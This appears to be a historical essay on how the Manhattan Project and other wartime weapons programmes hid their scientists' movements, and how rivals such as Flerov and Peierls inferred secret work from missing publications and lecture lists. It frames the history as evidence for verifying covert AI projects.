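# How states have hidden where their weapons scientists went, and whether AI researchers could be hidden the same way

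## The traces a scientist leaves and the ways to hide a move

Since 1939 several states have built weapons in secret with scientists whose names were already known to the outside world. The United States did so in the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that produced the first atomic bombs, and the Soviet Union, China and Iraq later ran secret weapons programmes of their own. Physicists, chemists and biologists publish papers, teach, travel and write letters, and a rival who follows these activities can notice when someone stops. The states therefore tried to hide the moves with secret addresses, false employers, new names and sometimes whole towns that they left off their maps.

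These methods matter for verification, which means checking whether a state has a programme that it denies. Verification has recently become a question for artificial intelligence too. A covert AI project, which a state conceals from other states or from inspectors, would need researchers as well as compute, meaning the specialised chips and processing used to train and run AI models. Hiding the researchers is a separate problem from hiding the chips, and most of the evidence about whether a state could hide researchers comes from the older weapons programmes.

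### What a working scientist leaves behind

In 1942 American officials wanted to know how far Germany had got with an atomic bomb. Vannevar Bush, who headed the government's wartime research office, hoped to find the German plants by their use of water and electricity. He had largely given up by late September, according to Houghton's doctoral dissertation on American atomic intelligence. Germany had ample power, and a plant could draw on the existing grid without a new power station that would reveal its location. There was also nothing to find, since Germany had dropped serious work on a bomb that summer. The effort then turned increasingly to tracking people. General Leslie Groves, the army officer who ran the Manhattan Project, set up an intelligence unit that listed the prominent Italian, French and German nuclear scientists with their probable locations. A London office, opened in December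 1943, was assigned to locate up to fifty German nuclear scientists and their suspected laboratories, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation.

Such a search can work because a scientific career produces records. A published paper carries its author's name, an institution and usually a date, so a run of papers shows where somebody worked, when and with whom. Universities print lists of who will teach what, and conference programmes list who will speak, in which city and on what day. In October 1942 two émigré physicists in America, Victor Weisskopf and Hans Bethe, learned that Werner Heisenberg, the German physicist their colleagues feared most, would lecture in Zurich that December. The news reached them through other physicists. Two of Heisenberg's former students had told a colleague in Zurich, who told Wolfgang Pauli in Princeton. Weisskopf offered to go to Zurich and kidnap Heisenberg,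 but the military authorities turned the plan down.

Moving house adds private and administrative traces. The scientist has a new home address, post has to be forwarded, children change schools, parents want to know where to visit, and somebody has to pay the salary. Wartime conscription adds more. The National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project* describes security staff reviewing the project's letters to the draft authorities about deferring key men, as well as its contractors' stock registration statements. The secret workplace also keeps files that could identify its staff to a foreign service. At Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb, Dorothy McKibbin typed an index card for each new arrival. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the cards give a name, marital status and dates of arrival and departure, and many add salary, address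 and family details.

Travel can leave traces that security officers might not think to look for. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam had agreed to join the Manhattan Project and knew only that he would be working in New Mexico. White Sands Missile Range Museum's *Life at Los Alamos* (2020) retells how he took a guidebook to the state from his university library and saw that its list of borrowers included several colleagues who had vanished a week or two earlier. Ulam could interpret the list because he already knew who was missing and which state mattered. The public library in Santa Fe also kept a register of its borrowers. When the library sent a letter to scientists at Los Alamos, security officers demanded to know how it had got so many of the scientists' names, according to Atlas Obscura's *The Librarian Who Guarded the Manhattan Project’s Secrets*.

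Colleagues' talk is often the quickest trace and the least reliable. Peter Debye, a Dutch physicist who had directed an institute in Berlin, reached the United States in January 1940 and gave a good first-hand account of who was working there. He reported that the authorities had forced him out and kept him ignorant of the work, but that practically everyone in Germany who knew atomic physics or isotope separation went in and out of the building. By contrast, a German physicist's son brought a false story from Switzerland that Germany already had a chain reaction going. The man he told passed it on to his friend, the physicist Leo Szilard, who sent it up to the leaders of the American project in June 1942. Houghton compares the process to the game of telephone, and in scientific matters a small slip in the retelling can change the meaning entirely.

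### Five audiences

A state with something to hide may have to deceive five audiences, which start out knowing very different things.

Foreign intelligence services, usually the most distant observers, seldom see the scientist in person, so they collect fragments of information and compare them over months or years. Groves had a unit doing this to Germany and expected the same in return. In his memoir, excerpted in Isegoria's *Piecing together of bits of published information is a prime source* (2025), he gives this as a reason for keeping even harmless-looking items out of print.

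Asking the press not to cover a subject can alert journalists to it. In June 1943 the American censorship office asked editors to avoid atomic energy and a list of related terms, which included decoys such as yttrium to obscure the subject. Groves agreed reluctantly, because every newsroom would learn from the request that the government was interested, though he later judged it essential. His staff did not try to keep the big production plants out of the local press. The Knoxville papers could print social notes about people at Oak Ridge, the site in Tennessee, because local readers could see that something was there and would have become curious if the papers never mentioned it.

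Colleagues and family notice an absence within days because, unlike outsiders, they know the person used to be around. Every worker on the Manhattan Project signed a pledge of silence, and the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Security and Secrecy* mentions parents who wanted to know what their children were doing and why their letters home were so guarded. Relatives mostly mean no harm, but they may repeat their guesses, and any explanation they are given has to hold up for years.

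A cover story can also be aimed at a programme's own staff. Officials at the Tennessee plant that separated uranium with electromagnets gave workers a plausible but false account of both the process and the product. This could work on people who ran the equipment, but hardly on those who designed the weapon. At Los Alamos, the laboratory's director, Robert Oppenheimer, insisted on weekly colloquia because hard problems needed open discussion, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation.

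Unlike all of these, inspectors have rights. A treaty or a United Nations Security Council resolution may entitle them to enter buildings, read personnel files and question employees. They can ask two colleagues the same question and compare the answers. But they come for limited periods, and the state has time to prepare.

A technique that works on one of these audiences often fails with another, or makes matters worse. An assumed name is enough to fool a hotel clerk but not a former student who recognizes the scientist. A false employer may satisfy the neighbours, while a specialist wonders why such a firm would employ a neutron physicist. Censorship keeps a subject out of the newspapers, but foreign readers who know the subject notice that it is missing. An inspector can use payroll records to test a story that the scientist's family would never think to check.

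### What each technique hides

A state might want to conceal four things about scientists' moves: that they have gone, where they went, what the work is for, and how many others went too. Most well-known techniques hide the destination. A post-box address is a numbered postal address that replaces the name and location of a secret workplace, as a box in Santa Fe did for wartime Los Alamos. A closed town is a guarded settlement that public maps omit and whose residents may not say where they live. An assumed name is a false personal name that a scientist uses for travel, letters or records. Wellerstein's *Documents from Restricted Data* lists a 1944 security account of "Nicholas Baker", who was the Danish physicist Niels Bohr. In Manhattan Project correspondence, the physicist Arthur Compton became A. H. Comas. All three techniques still leave an empty office that anyone walking past can see.

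Other techniques hide the purpose of the work. Compartmentalization means giving each person only the information their task requires. According to the National Counterintelligence Center, the Manhattan Project's regulations imposed this rule and also required staff to work in small teams that could not discuss or inspect one another's work. Cover is a false but plausible account of where a person works or what an organisation does. The Soviets called a prepared cover story a legend. A legend could have several layers for different audiences, so that somebody who saw through the outer story found another underneath.

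Large movements of people or materials are harder to disguise, and the usual method is to spread them out. Managers of the Manhattan Project's plants had instructions to divide raw-material orders among several suppliers so that no single firm could work out what they were for. A state can likewise take a few scientists from each of many institutions, or put them on the payrolls of many employers.

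Only a couple of techniques hide the absence itself. One is continued civilian publishing, in which the scientist joins the secret programme but keeps publishing under the previous affiliation, either on harmless subjects or from older unpublished results. The other is a cover employer, a real or invented organisation listed as the scientist's employer in place of the secret one. How well this works depends on the organisation. If the scientist stays on the old university's staff list, nothing visible changes. If the cover is a new, dull-sounding firm, the move is visible but has an ordinary explanation. Withholding papers protects the content of the work but makes the absence more visible, because others can count the drop in publications.

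### How much a silence proves

In *A Theorem for Prediction*, an article on probability in intelligence work that the CIA later released, Zlotnick observed that evidence seldom settles a case and usually just makes a hypothesis more or less likely. How much the likelihood changes depends on two quantities. The base rate is how often a sign, for example that a scientist stops publishing, occurs for ordinary reasons such as illness, administration, a long experiment or a move into industry. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the sign if the secret programme exists, divided by its probability if it does not. An indicator is any observable sign for which that ratio is above one.

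In an invented example, a country has 1,000 physicists and a secret programme recruits 30 of them. The following year, 90% of the recruits publish nothing, as do 20% of the other physicists.

- Silent recruits: 90% of 30, which is 27.
- Silent non-recruits: 20% of 970, which is 194.
- Share of the silent who are recruits: 27 out of 221, or about 12%.

A recruit is four and a half times as likely to be silent as a colleague who stayed put, but there are so many more non-recruits that about seven in eight silent physicists are not recruits. One physicist's silence is even weaker evidence that a programme exists. With the programme, 22.1% of physicists are silent, and without it, 20% would be, so the likelihood ratio is only about 1.1.

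A second sign helps if it is independent of the first. If 90% of recruits and 20% of the others also disappear from the teaching lists, recruits make up about 38% of the physicists who show both signs. In practice a sabbatical or a long illness produces both signs, so they are not independent and the true figure would be lower.

The programme is easier to detect if all 30 recruits come from one subfield of 60 people. Without a programme, the analyst expects 20% of the 60, or 12, to be silent. With it, 27 recruits and 6 others are silent, 33 in all. The standard deviation, which measures how much the count varies by chance from year to year, is the square root of 60 × 0.2 × 0.8, about 3.1. The excess of 21 is nearly seven standard deviations, which chance practically never produces. Across all 1,000 physicists, the same excess would be about 1.7 standard deviations, which an analyst could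 easily dismiss. The calculation assumes that people fall silent independently. A closed journal or a cancelled grant could quiet a whole subfield at once, so the analyst still has to rule out such causes.

Suppose next that the programme lets some recruits keep publishing, so that only 45% fall silent. The expected number of silent researchers in the subfield drops to 19.5, about 2.4 standard deviations above the number expected without recruitment. A subfield of that size with no recruits would have 20 or more silent researchers about 1% of the time. Someone who checks a hundred subfields should expect about one false alarm, and cannot tell from the count alone whether a given alarm is false.

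This kind of concealment works by bringing the two rates of silence closer together. If recruits fell silent exactly as often as everyone else, the likelihood ratio would be one, and the analyst could learn nothing from counting papers, however many years of journals were available. A state can also narrow the gap by making other scientists fall silent more often. If 90% of recruits still fall silent but the rate among the others rises from 20% to 60%, the excess in the subfield again comes to about 2.4 standard deviations. A general mobilisation has a similar effect, because physicists who leave to work on radar also stop publishing. Silence among the others hides recruits less well when it covers a single subject. Once American physicists began holding back papers on uranium fission in 1940, a silent fission physicist no longer stood out from colleagues, but the shortage of fission papers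 was conspicuous within physics.

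## 1939–1942: Physicists stop publishing, and rivals notice

The shortage of fission papers in 1940 began with Leo Szilard. As a refugee in England in 1933, he had realised that if one neutron could make a nucleus emit two, the process might sustain itself as a chain reaction and release enormous energy. He patented the idea, which was then the only way a scientist could control the use of his work, and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that nuclear physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. According to Weart's *Scientists with a secret*, a history that draws on the physicists' letters and cables, the leading British physicists thought his chain reaction unworkable, suspected him of wanting money from the patent and found the idea of secrecy alien.

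### Szilard's appeal and the Paris group

At the end of 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Germany, with Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch in Scandinavia, found that a neutron can split a uranium nucleus. Szilard heard the news in New York in January 1939 and took his worries to Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, who had fled Fascist Italy weeks earlier. Fermi answered the suggestion of secrecy with "Nuts!" Szilard later recalled that both men wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took that to mean playing down the chance of a chain reaction, while Szilard took it to mean assuming one would happen and taking precautions.

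On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, whose group in Paris he rightly guessed was working on fission. He said that bombs might be possible and that he might later send a cable proposing that everyone stop publishing. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot about his own fission experiments, but did not mention secrecy. Joliot and his collaborators, Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski, now knew that they had a competitor and had no sign that he would wait for them. Weeks passed without a cable, and in mid-March they published proof in *Nature* that a splitting uranium nucleus releases neutrons.

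The Columbia group had the same result and sent its papers to the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, on 16 March, the day after German troops marched into what was left of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and Edward Teller, another Hungarian refugee, then persuaded Fermi to ask the journal to delay publication. When the French note appeared, Fermi thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard disagreed, because nobody had yet published the most important number, how many neutrons each fission releases. He also argued that continuing to hold the papers back would persuade Joliot to withhold his results too, since the Americans could read the French results but the French could not read the American ones.

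Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Halban a detailed plan on 31 March. Authors would send papers to journals as usual, to establish who had been first, but the journals would delay printing them. Manuscripts would circulate among cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark. Two prominent British physicists promised support, and a group in Washington with related results agreed to hold back future papers. Niels Bohr doubted that anyone could make a fission bomb or keep the matter secret, but he drafted a letter asking his institute in Copenhagen to delay publication. Only the French had not yet agreed.

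The Paris group refused for several reasons, most of them sensible given what they knew. They thought a bomb was many years away, which was true of the only design then under discussion, one that used tons of natural uranium. The pact looked to them like the private project of two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group, and they doubted that everyone would keep to it. They worried that if others published first, they might lose the money they needed to develop nuclear power. They also didn't expect manuscripts circulating among four countries to stay out of German hands.

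A mistake in a news release also counted against the proposal. Science Service, an American news agency, had reported that the Washington group had already found the neutrons. In fact that group had seen only a harmless side effect, a few neutrons that appear seconds after fission. Joliot's team cabled that the proposal was "very reasonable but comes too late", then cabled again in favour of publishing. On 22 April *Nature* printed their estimate of three to four neutrons per fission, against a true value of about 2.5. According to Weart, the physicist George Thomson then decided to warn the British government, three German scientists wrote to Berlin ministries, and the paper may also have prompted Soviet physicists to write to their Academy of Sciences.

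### How the journals held papers back

When war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission and on anything else of military interest. American journals kept publishing such work. The US government's uranium committee did very little, and when Szilard raised secrecy with it in April 1940, an admiral attending as an observer suggested that the scientists censor themselves.

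Szilard had already started. In February he had asked the *Physical Review* to hold back his own long paper on how a reactor might work, and he then persuaded a graduate student, Herbert Anderson, to withdraw a thesis that was already in proof. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard next asked him to keep a measurement secret. Fermi and Anderson had found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, so it could serve as the moderator, the material that slows neutrons enough to keep a reactor going. George Pegram, the senior physicist who oversaw the Columbia group, finally asked Fermi to withhold the figure. Later that year German scientists measured carbon themselves, wrongly concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons, and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart thinks publishing the figure could conceivably have changed the course of the war.

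Szilard's personal appeals could not reach everyone. In June 1940 the *Physical Review* printed a letter from two Berkeley physicists, Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson, reporting that they had made element 93, later called neptunium, from uranium. They had not realised that this was the first step towards plutonium, a better bomb material than anything then known. Scientists as far away as Britain protested against the letter's publication.

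Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, then made the withholding systematic without any government official taking part. On a committee of the National Research Council, an arm of the National Academy of Sciences, he argued for censorship. This led to a committee on publications, with Breit in charge of its uranium section. He wrote to journal editors on his own initiative, and within a few weeks they were sending him fission papers before printing them. Committee members commented on the papers by post, cleared the harmless ones, and circulated the rest to a limited number of researchers. Breit expected to print the withheld papers eventually, each with its original date and a note thanking the author for their public spirit.

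The dates answered an objection Szilard had heard from younger colleagues, that a physicist without a reputation loses most by staying silent. Szilard had suggested paying such people extra. Breit's plan cost almost nothing and preserved their claim to the discovery. Glenn Seaborg, McMillan and two colleagues submitted their first report on element 94, later named plutonium, in January 1941, and Seaborg and two of the others sent the confirmation in March. Both papers appeared in the *Physical Review* in April 1946 (APS News, *How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published*, 2024). The editor, John Tate, had a list of 18 withheld items, and even then he checked with the president of the American Physical Society, who was nervous about "spy scare hysteria". Seaborg and McMillan shared the 1951 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the work.

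### Flerov's letter

In 1940 the Soviet physicists Georgy Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak, both students of the Leningrad physicist Igor Kurchatov, reported spontaneous fission, in which uranium nuclei split without a neutron hitting them. They had repeated the experiment at night in a Moscow metro station to rule out cosmic rays, according to Kovalchuk, Fedoseeva and Yatsishina (2025), in *Kurchatov Institute for science of the Great Victory*. In an active field, other physicists should have taken up such a result. By 1942 Flerov was a Red Army officer, and when he got hold of foreign journals he saw that nobody was publishing on the subject. He also noticed that nobody was citing him, according to Wellerstein (2013), in *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project*. He concluded that the Americans must have a secret nuclear programme and wrote to Stalin, urging him to resume uranium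 research.

Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, an article marking the anniversary of Flerov's birth, reports that the army recalled him from the front in 1943 because Soviet intelligence had confirmed the Western work. The article also comes close to the popular version, in which his letter started the Soviet bomb program and American secrecy therefore gave the secret away.

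Soviet spies had reported on the Allied bomb projects well before Flerov wrote his letter. Intelligence sources described British and American efforts to build a fission weapon shortly after Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941, according to Högselius and Klüppelberg in *Bomb geographies*. A second channel opened through Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee physicist whom Rudolf Peierls hired in the summer of 1941 to work on the British bomb. MI5's *Klaus Fuchs* dates his offer of information to late 1941, while The National Archives' *Klaus Fuchs, atom spy* puts it in 1942. In a 1944 report to Lavrenty Beria, head of the Soviet secret police, state security commissar Boris Merkulov wrote that agents had supplied important data on the start of American work in 1942 and 1943 (*Letter from Boris Merkulov*). The text of that report is known from a popular book on Soviet espionage, so it deserves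 less weight than the British evidence.

Soviet physicists could think of a bomb without the clue of a silence abroad. In February 1941 Viktor Maslov, a physicist in Kharkov, asked for a special uranium laboratory. *Letter from V.A. Maslov to People's Commissar of Defence of USSR* (1941) based the case on recent research, most of it published abroad, and suggested that uranium-235 could serve as a powerful explosive. Leading Moscow scientists had strongly criticised the idea, and his request failed. Soviet scientists had therefore learned more from the open literature up to 1940 than they could learn from its later absence. Flerov could infer from the silence that somebody was hiding something, but not, for instance, that carbon worked as a moderator.

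On 28 September 1942 the State Defence Committee, the body that ran the Soviet war effort, ordered the Academy of Sciences to resume uranium work and report by April 1943 on whether a bomb was possible. The Wilson Center attributes Stalin's decision to prodding by his own scientists and to intelligence reports, without ranking the two. Flerov's letter was part of the prodding. Its separate effect is hard to measure, but it may have helped because its evidence, the papers missing from a scientific journal, was largely independent of the spies. An agent's report can be a plant, but emptying a journal for two years would be an elaborate way to support a false one. No crash effort followed. The new laboratory under Kurchatov had about 100 people in 1944, including support staff, and that September he was still pleading with Beria for more backing.

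Flerov was right in 1942, but the same reasoning would have misled him two years earlier. Breit's committee closed the American fission literature in the summer of 1940 as a precaution, when the government's uranium committee was nearly inactive and there was no bomb project to protect. Kovalchuk and colleagues date the Manhattan Project to that summer, about two years too early, which is roughly the mistake a reader of the journals would have made at the time. A subject's disappearance from print is good evidence that someone thinks it dangerous, but much weaker evidence of how many people are working on it.

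### The same silence, read in Berlin

German physicists could see the same gap. In 1945 the Allies held ten of them at Farm Hall, an English country house, and secretly recorded their conversations. In the transcripts, Hahn remarks that British and American journals had carried no work on uranium fission since January 1940. By Weart's account, that date is several months too early for the American journals, and Hahn may have been relying on memory. There is no sign that he or anyone else in Germany drew Flerov's conclusion during the war.

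They had other clues. Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, who worked closely with Werner Heisenberg, remembered a 1940 letter from an acquaintance who was separating isotopes with General Electric. He said the man "wasn't really very good", and that the Americans' using him at all showed they were working on the problem. An informant in Switzerland once told Heisenberg of a new American heavy water plant. Yet when Heisenberg heard about Hiroshima, he at first guessed that some amateur had bluffed the Americans.

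Wellerstein attributes much of this to arrogance. The Germans thought they were well ahead and that the Allies would want to buy their reactor research after the war, so they had little reason to ask why fission papers had disappeared from American journals. The absence may also have seemed less striking because German scientists were themselves withholding anything of military interest, and could expect an enemy to do the same whether or not it had a bomb project. Flerov had clearer evidence, since he knew of one result that deserved a response and got none.

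It is unclear how the Germans would have interpreted missing names. According to the historian Stan Norris, in a comment on Wellerstein's article, Groves used captured German agents to send home a false message in 1944. It described a small American effort and listed people at certain universities who were not involved in the real one. Groves thought the Germans would more readily believe in a feeble programme than in none. Wellerstein replied that a well-coordinated German intelligence service should have asked where Fermi was.

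### Peierls reads the lecture lists

Physicists in Britain correctly interpreted evidence that pointed the other way. Peierls, the German-born physicist who had calculated with Frisch in 1940 that a few kilograms of uranium-235 would make a bomb, had good reason to fear that Germany was doing the same. British intelligence asked him, through an intermediary, how to find out. He suggested watching whether people likely to be involved were away from their universities or had many visitors, and he sent a list of names headed by Heisenberg. He was horrified when the officers replied that Heisenberg had lectured in Cambridge in 1939 and that they had no record of his leaving the country.

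Peierls then did the work himself, as he describes in *Rudolf Peierls talks about working with intelligence officers*, an oral history excerpt from the American Institute of Physics. Every semester the *Physikalische Zeitschrift*, a German physics journal, listed the physics lectures at every German university. Peierls thought the lists almost impossible to fake, because local people would notice if a university announced a lecturer who wasn't there. He found practically all the German physicists in their normal places, teaching their normal subjects. A British or American list would have looked very different, because the war had pulled physicists into atomic work and many other jobs.

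That comparison showed Peierls what a country looks like when it mobilises its physicists, a picture Flerov did not have. He also looked for exceptions, and found that Heisenberg was missing from the lists. A Leipzig student thanked another professor, Friedrich Hund, in a paper on a subject that would have interested Heisenberg, so Heisenberg was either away or too busy. When Heisenberg lectured in Vienna, his material was old. Peierls also noticed that Karl Wirtz was among those summarising papers on nuclear physics and isotope separation for an abstracting journal. Heisenberg and Wirtz were both among the ten men at Farm Hall. Peierls admitted that he had not found everyone, but judged that there was "some mild work going on, but no crash program".

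He was right, though he could not have known it from the lists alone. The German uranium work was spread over about nine institutes whose directors set their own aims, and many of the researchers kept their university posts. As Debye's report on the Berlin institute had implied, a professor could teach one day a week and separate isotopes on the others, and the list would still be accurate. The lists would also have left out engineers and industrial chemists, whom a large project needs in great numbers.

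A hypothetical example shows how much Peierls could learn from the lists. Suppose he started out thinking there was an even chance that Germany had a large project, and that such a project would more likely gather its staff in a few places, as Los Alamos later did, than leave them in their posts.

| | Chance before reading | Chance of normal-looking lists if true | Chance after reading |
|---|---|---|---|
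| No large project | 50% | 95% | 83% |
| Large project, staff gathered | 40% | 2% | 1% |
| Large project, staff left in post | 10% | 90% | 16% |

The lists all but rule out a project that gathered its staff in one place, and they lower the chance of any large project from 50% to about 17%. But they raise the chance of a project that left its staff in their posts from 10% to 16%, and more semesters of normal lists would hardly change that. Evidence of how the professors spent the rest of the week, such as the Leipzig student's choice of whom to thank, could change it.

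## 1942–1945: How the Manhattan Project hid its staff

Peierls had been looking for signs that a country was pulling its physicists out of their universities, as the United States was now doing. From 1942 the Army, which had taken over the atomic work, gathered many of the best-known physicists in a few places. Anyone who compared American teaching lists from before and after could have seen the gaps. Security officers could not fill those gaps, so they tried to hide where the missing people had gone, what they were doing and how many there were.

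### From the offer to the mesa

Recruiters offered Richard Baker, a 25-year-old physical chemist at a company in Chicago, war work without telling him where it was or what it was for. In *Secrecy*, an oral history page from the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, he recalls them saying that the project was vital to defence, that he would find it technically challenging, and that his company would give him leave of absence. Oppenheimer showed him a picture of a pond with two swans, a canoe and mountains behind. Baker accepted on trust, and by the time he reached Los Alamos, construction had turned the pond into a mud hole.

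Leave of absence suited a secret employer because it kept the scientist's old job open and gave colleagues an ordinary wartime explanation for the departure without naming the new employer.

The project told recruits to buy their rail tickets to New Mexico at a variety of stations. According to Atlas Obscura, one Princeton physicist recalled that he and his colleagues had to avoid the local station because it was so small that a run of tickets to Albuquerque might raise suspicion. Suppose that such a station normally sells a ticket to New Mexico about once a month. The clerk would then sell at least one in about one week out of five, so a single sale would not seem unusual, but ten in a week would almost never happen by chance. If ten physicists use ten different stations, each clerk sees an ordinary sale, and only somebody with the records of all ten could find the cluster. The precaution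 was good enough against station gossip, but it could not stop Ulam from finding the same cluster among the borrowers of a library book.

Early in 1943 the physicist Nicholas Metropolis set off with cryptic instructions for getting to Santa Fe and then to room 9 of the Bishop Building. The Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security* describes how he found no door marked 9, worked out from the marked rooms which blank door it must be, and knocked. Somebody inside asked whether he was expected. He said he thought so, gave his name, and was told to go to 109 East Palace, where Dorothy McKibbin received new arrivals. Other recruits had letters directing them to her office, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory (2020).

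The last stage of the trip was about 35 miles of partly unpaved road with a single-lane suspension bridge. For the first six months, two seven-passenger station wagons could carry everyone who needed to travel, and buses replaced them as the town grew. These details come from Los Alamos Scientific Laboratory's *Manhattan District History Nonscientific Aspects of Los Alamos Project Y* (1973), by Edith Truslow, an Army lieutenant who served there. Secrecy made her job harder, because staff had settled many matters by word of mouth and destroyed some of the papers. She relied partly on people who were still on the site in 1946.

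Recruits at Los Alamos could not receive visitors, and their families could not live in Santa Fe or any other town within 40 miles. According to the Department of Energy, residents could leave the immediate area only in emergencies until the autumn of 1944, and Santa Fe and Albuquerque stayed off limits after that. Some scientists borrowed books from the Santa Fe library under their own names, so the ban cannot have held completely.

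### An address in a post-office box

Outsiders wrote to recruits at post-office boxes in Santa Fe. In *The covers and letters that document atomic bomb’s design, assembly and testing*, the postal historian Lawrence worked out who used which box from surviving envelopes, a 1946 article by a stamp collector who had worked at Los Alamos, and a list that a news agency published in October 1945. He also found boxes in other cities.

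| Address | Who used it |
|---|---|
| Box 1663, Santa Fe | Civilian scientists and technicians, and at first soldiers in technical jobs |
| Box 180, Santa Fe | Soldiers in technical jobs, from May 1945 |
| Box 1539, Santa Fe | The Army's management and recruiting office in the Bishop Building |
| Box 527, Santa Fe | Guards, mail censors and members of the Women's Army Corps |
| Boxes 169 and 1036, Santa Fe | Unknown; collectors have found no letters |
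| Box 5370, Los Angeles | Subscriptions to scientific journals |
| Box 2610, Washington | Headquarters, and people who moved between sites |
| Box 42, New York | Contracts and finance |
| Box 5207, Chicago | The Metallurgical Laboratory, which developed the first reactors |

The boxes hid the laboratory's location from anyone who had only an envelope, but they did much less to hide that the staff were together. Letters from two missing physicists, both giving Box 1663, would have shown that the writers had the same employer near Santa Fe. Giving each group its own box would have avoided this, but the Army opened Box 180 because so many soldier-scientists had arrived that one box could no longer handle the mail. Santa Fe's postal workers could see even more clearly that the staff were together. The news agency's story called the people behind the boxes the city's "invisible population" and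 put their number at 6,000.

A physics laboratory's orders would also stand out in a small New Mexico town. According to Atlas Obscura, the Los Alamos library obtained about 1,200 books and the complete back runs of 50 journals through the University of California, and had them sent to Los Angeles first. The parcels would attract less attention in a large city with many libraries and colleges.

Everyday documents took more work to disguise because state and county offices issued them. The security office handled certain key people's car registrations, driving licences, income-tax returns, insurance policies and ration coupons under code names and numbers. New Mexico agreed to issue licences and accept tax forms with numbers instead of names, provided the commanding officer kept the real details at headquarters, where the state could consult them. Sandoval County's ration board made a similar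 arrangement in the autumn of 1943, when the project issued the new ration books itself and kept the applications.

These arrangements hid names from clerks who might gossip and spies who might read the files. They depended on state officials who knew that the Army was hiding people and agreed to help. Someone who saw the licences without names could still have worked out that secret residents existed and roughly how many had cars, though nothing suggests that anyone tried to count them.

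Truslow writes that the size of the Los Alamos population was also highly classified, so the laboratory attempted no census until April 1946. She estimates that about 1,500 people were there in January 1943, nearly all of them construction workers, and 5,675 by the end of 1944. Births were harder to hide. According to the Science History Institute's *Life on ‘The Mesa’*, 80 babies were born at Los Alamos in the first year and more than 200 by the end of the war, and each birth certificate gave "Post Office Box 1663" as the place of birth. A registrar who saw only a few of these certificates might have taken the entry for a clerical oddity, but the whole set would have revealed that there was a town.

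### Other names, other employers

Everyone on the project went by the title "engineer", according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Mail Censorship* (2018). The Army was building bases all over the country, so an engineer in New Mexico needed no explanation, as a theoretical physicist would have.

A dull title could not hide a scientist whose name revealed too much, so prominent scientists travelled under assumed names. Oppenheimer became James Oberhelm, Bohr became Nicholas Baker and Compton became A. H. Comas. Each alias kept its owner's initials, which would match monogrammed luggage but would also help anybody who was already suspicious.

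Famous scientists also had bodyguards, who needed cover too. Colonel James Marshall, the first officer in charge of the Manhattan District, suggested that they work as drivers to hide their real job. Compton's guard, a former Chicago policeman, travelled as his special assistant and joined the local police force whenever Compton was living at Oak Ridge. In June 1943 Colonel Boris Pash, a counterintelligence officer who distrusted Oppenheimer's past links with Communists, recommended telling Oppenheimer that two guards would protect him from Axis agents. According to the National Counterintelligence Center, the guards would in fact be counterintelligence men who also kept watch on him.

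The organisations had names that revealed little about their work. The Army runs its construction work through engineer districts, so the Manhattan District sounded like another one. Fermi's group at the University of Chicago, which achieved the first chain reaction, worked in the Metallurgical Laboratory, and Columbia University had a laboratory for "Substitute Alloy Materials".

Ordinary institutions also served as the employers of record. Groves first wanted the Los Alamos scientists to be Army officers in uniform, but gave way when many of Oppenheimer's prospective recruits objected. The University of California ran the technical work under contract and employed the scientists, while companies such as Du Pont hired for the production plants. Although the university really did employ the scientists, it had much the same effect on paper as a cover employer. A physicist who works for a university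 looks like any other physicist, apart from the odd combination, in this case, of a Californian employer and a New Mexico address.

### Letters, and a rumour that nobody wanted

Mail censorship at Los Alamos began in December 1943, after a false rumour that it already existed. Residents had started saying that the Army was secretly reading their post, perhaps because a few letters had been opened by mistake. Groves ordered an investigation, which found no such practice. Since the question had come up, he and Oppenheimer decided that censorship would be useful. Censors also reviewed telegrams and monitored some long-distance calls.

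Los Alamos residents could write that they were in New Mexico, but could not be more specific. They could not name colleagues or mention anyone's profession, any detail of the work, or the number of people there. These restrictions covered much the same information that Peierls wanted about Germany: who was missing, what they specialised in and whether many others had gone too. A parent who learned that a son worked with Hans Bethe would have had a better clue than most descriptions of the work.

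Residents handed in their outgoing letters unsealed. Oppenheimer insisted that censors cut nothing from incoming letters and send the recipient a note about any breach, but the censors did not always obey. Lawrence owns the envelope of a letter sent to a soldier at Box 1663 in early 1945, and a censor had deleted a passage from that letter. Oppenheimer once intervened for a man whose mother's letter arrived with pieces missing. Collectors have found censors' seals only on incoming mail. If that reflects the practice, families saw no official stamp on the mail they received and noticed only that the letters were oddly vague.

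The physicist Richard Feynman and his wife wrote to each other in code for fun. Lawrence writes that officials forbade this, but according to the museum, the officials settled for a key, which she enclosed so that the censors could read each message first. Either way, the dispute shows that censors can remove a forbidden fact but cannot tell whether two people who know each other well have agreed on a private meaning for a harmless sentence.

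People in Santa Fe saw the trucks and soldiers and speculated about them. Oppenheimer sent the physicist Robert Serber and his wife Charlotte, who ran the laboratory's library, to a bar in town to spread the story that the scientists were building an electric rocket. According to Atlas Obscura, which takes the episode from the book *Bomb*, Charlotte danced with a local man and pressed him to guess what was going on up the hill. He said he didn't know or care, and asked for another dance. The story gave the secret town a believable military purpose, but it would spread only if listeners were curious enough to repeat it, and the Serbers may have had more trouble with indifference than with speculation.

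### Groves's rule and Oppenheimer's exception

Cover was meant for outsiders, so Groves relied on compartmentalization, which he called "the very heart of security", to limit what the project's tens of thousands of staff knew. His officers applied it to drawings and purchases as well as conversation. They divided the blueprints of the production plants so that nobody could learn much about the whole from one set, and they told suppliers not to make and assemble a piece of equipment in the same place. The rule also applied to members of Congress until early 1944, when the project needed at least $600 million for the next financial year and its leaders had to brief a few senior politicians.

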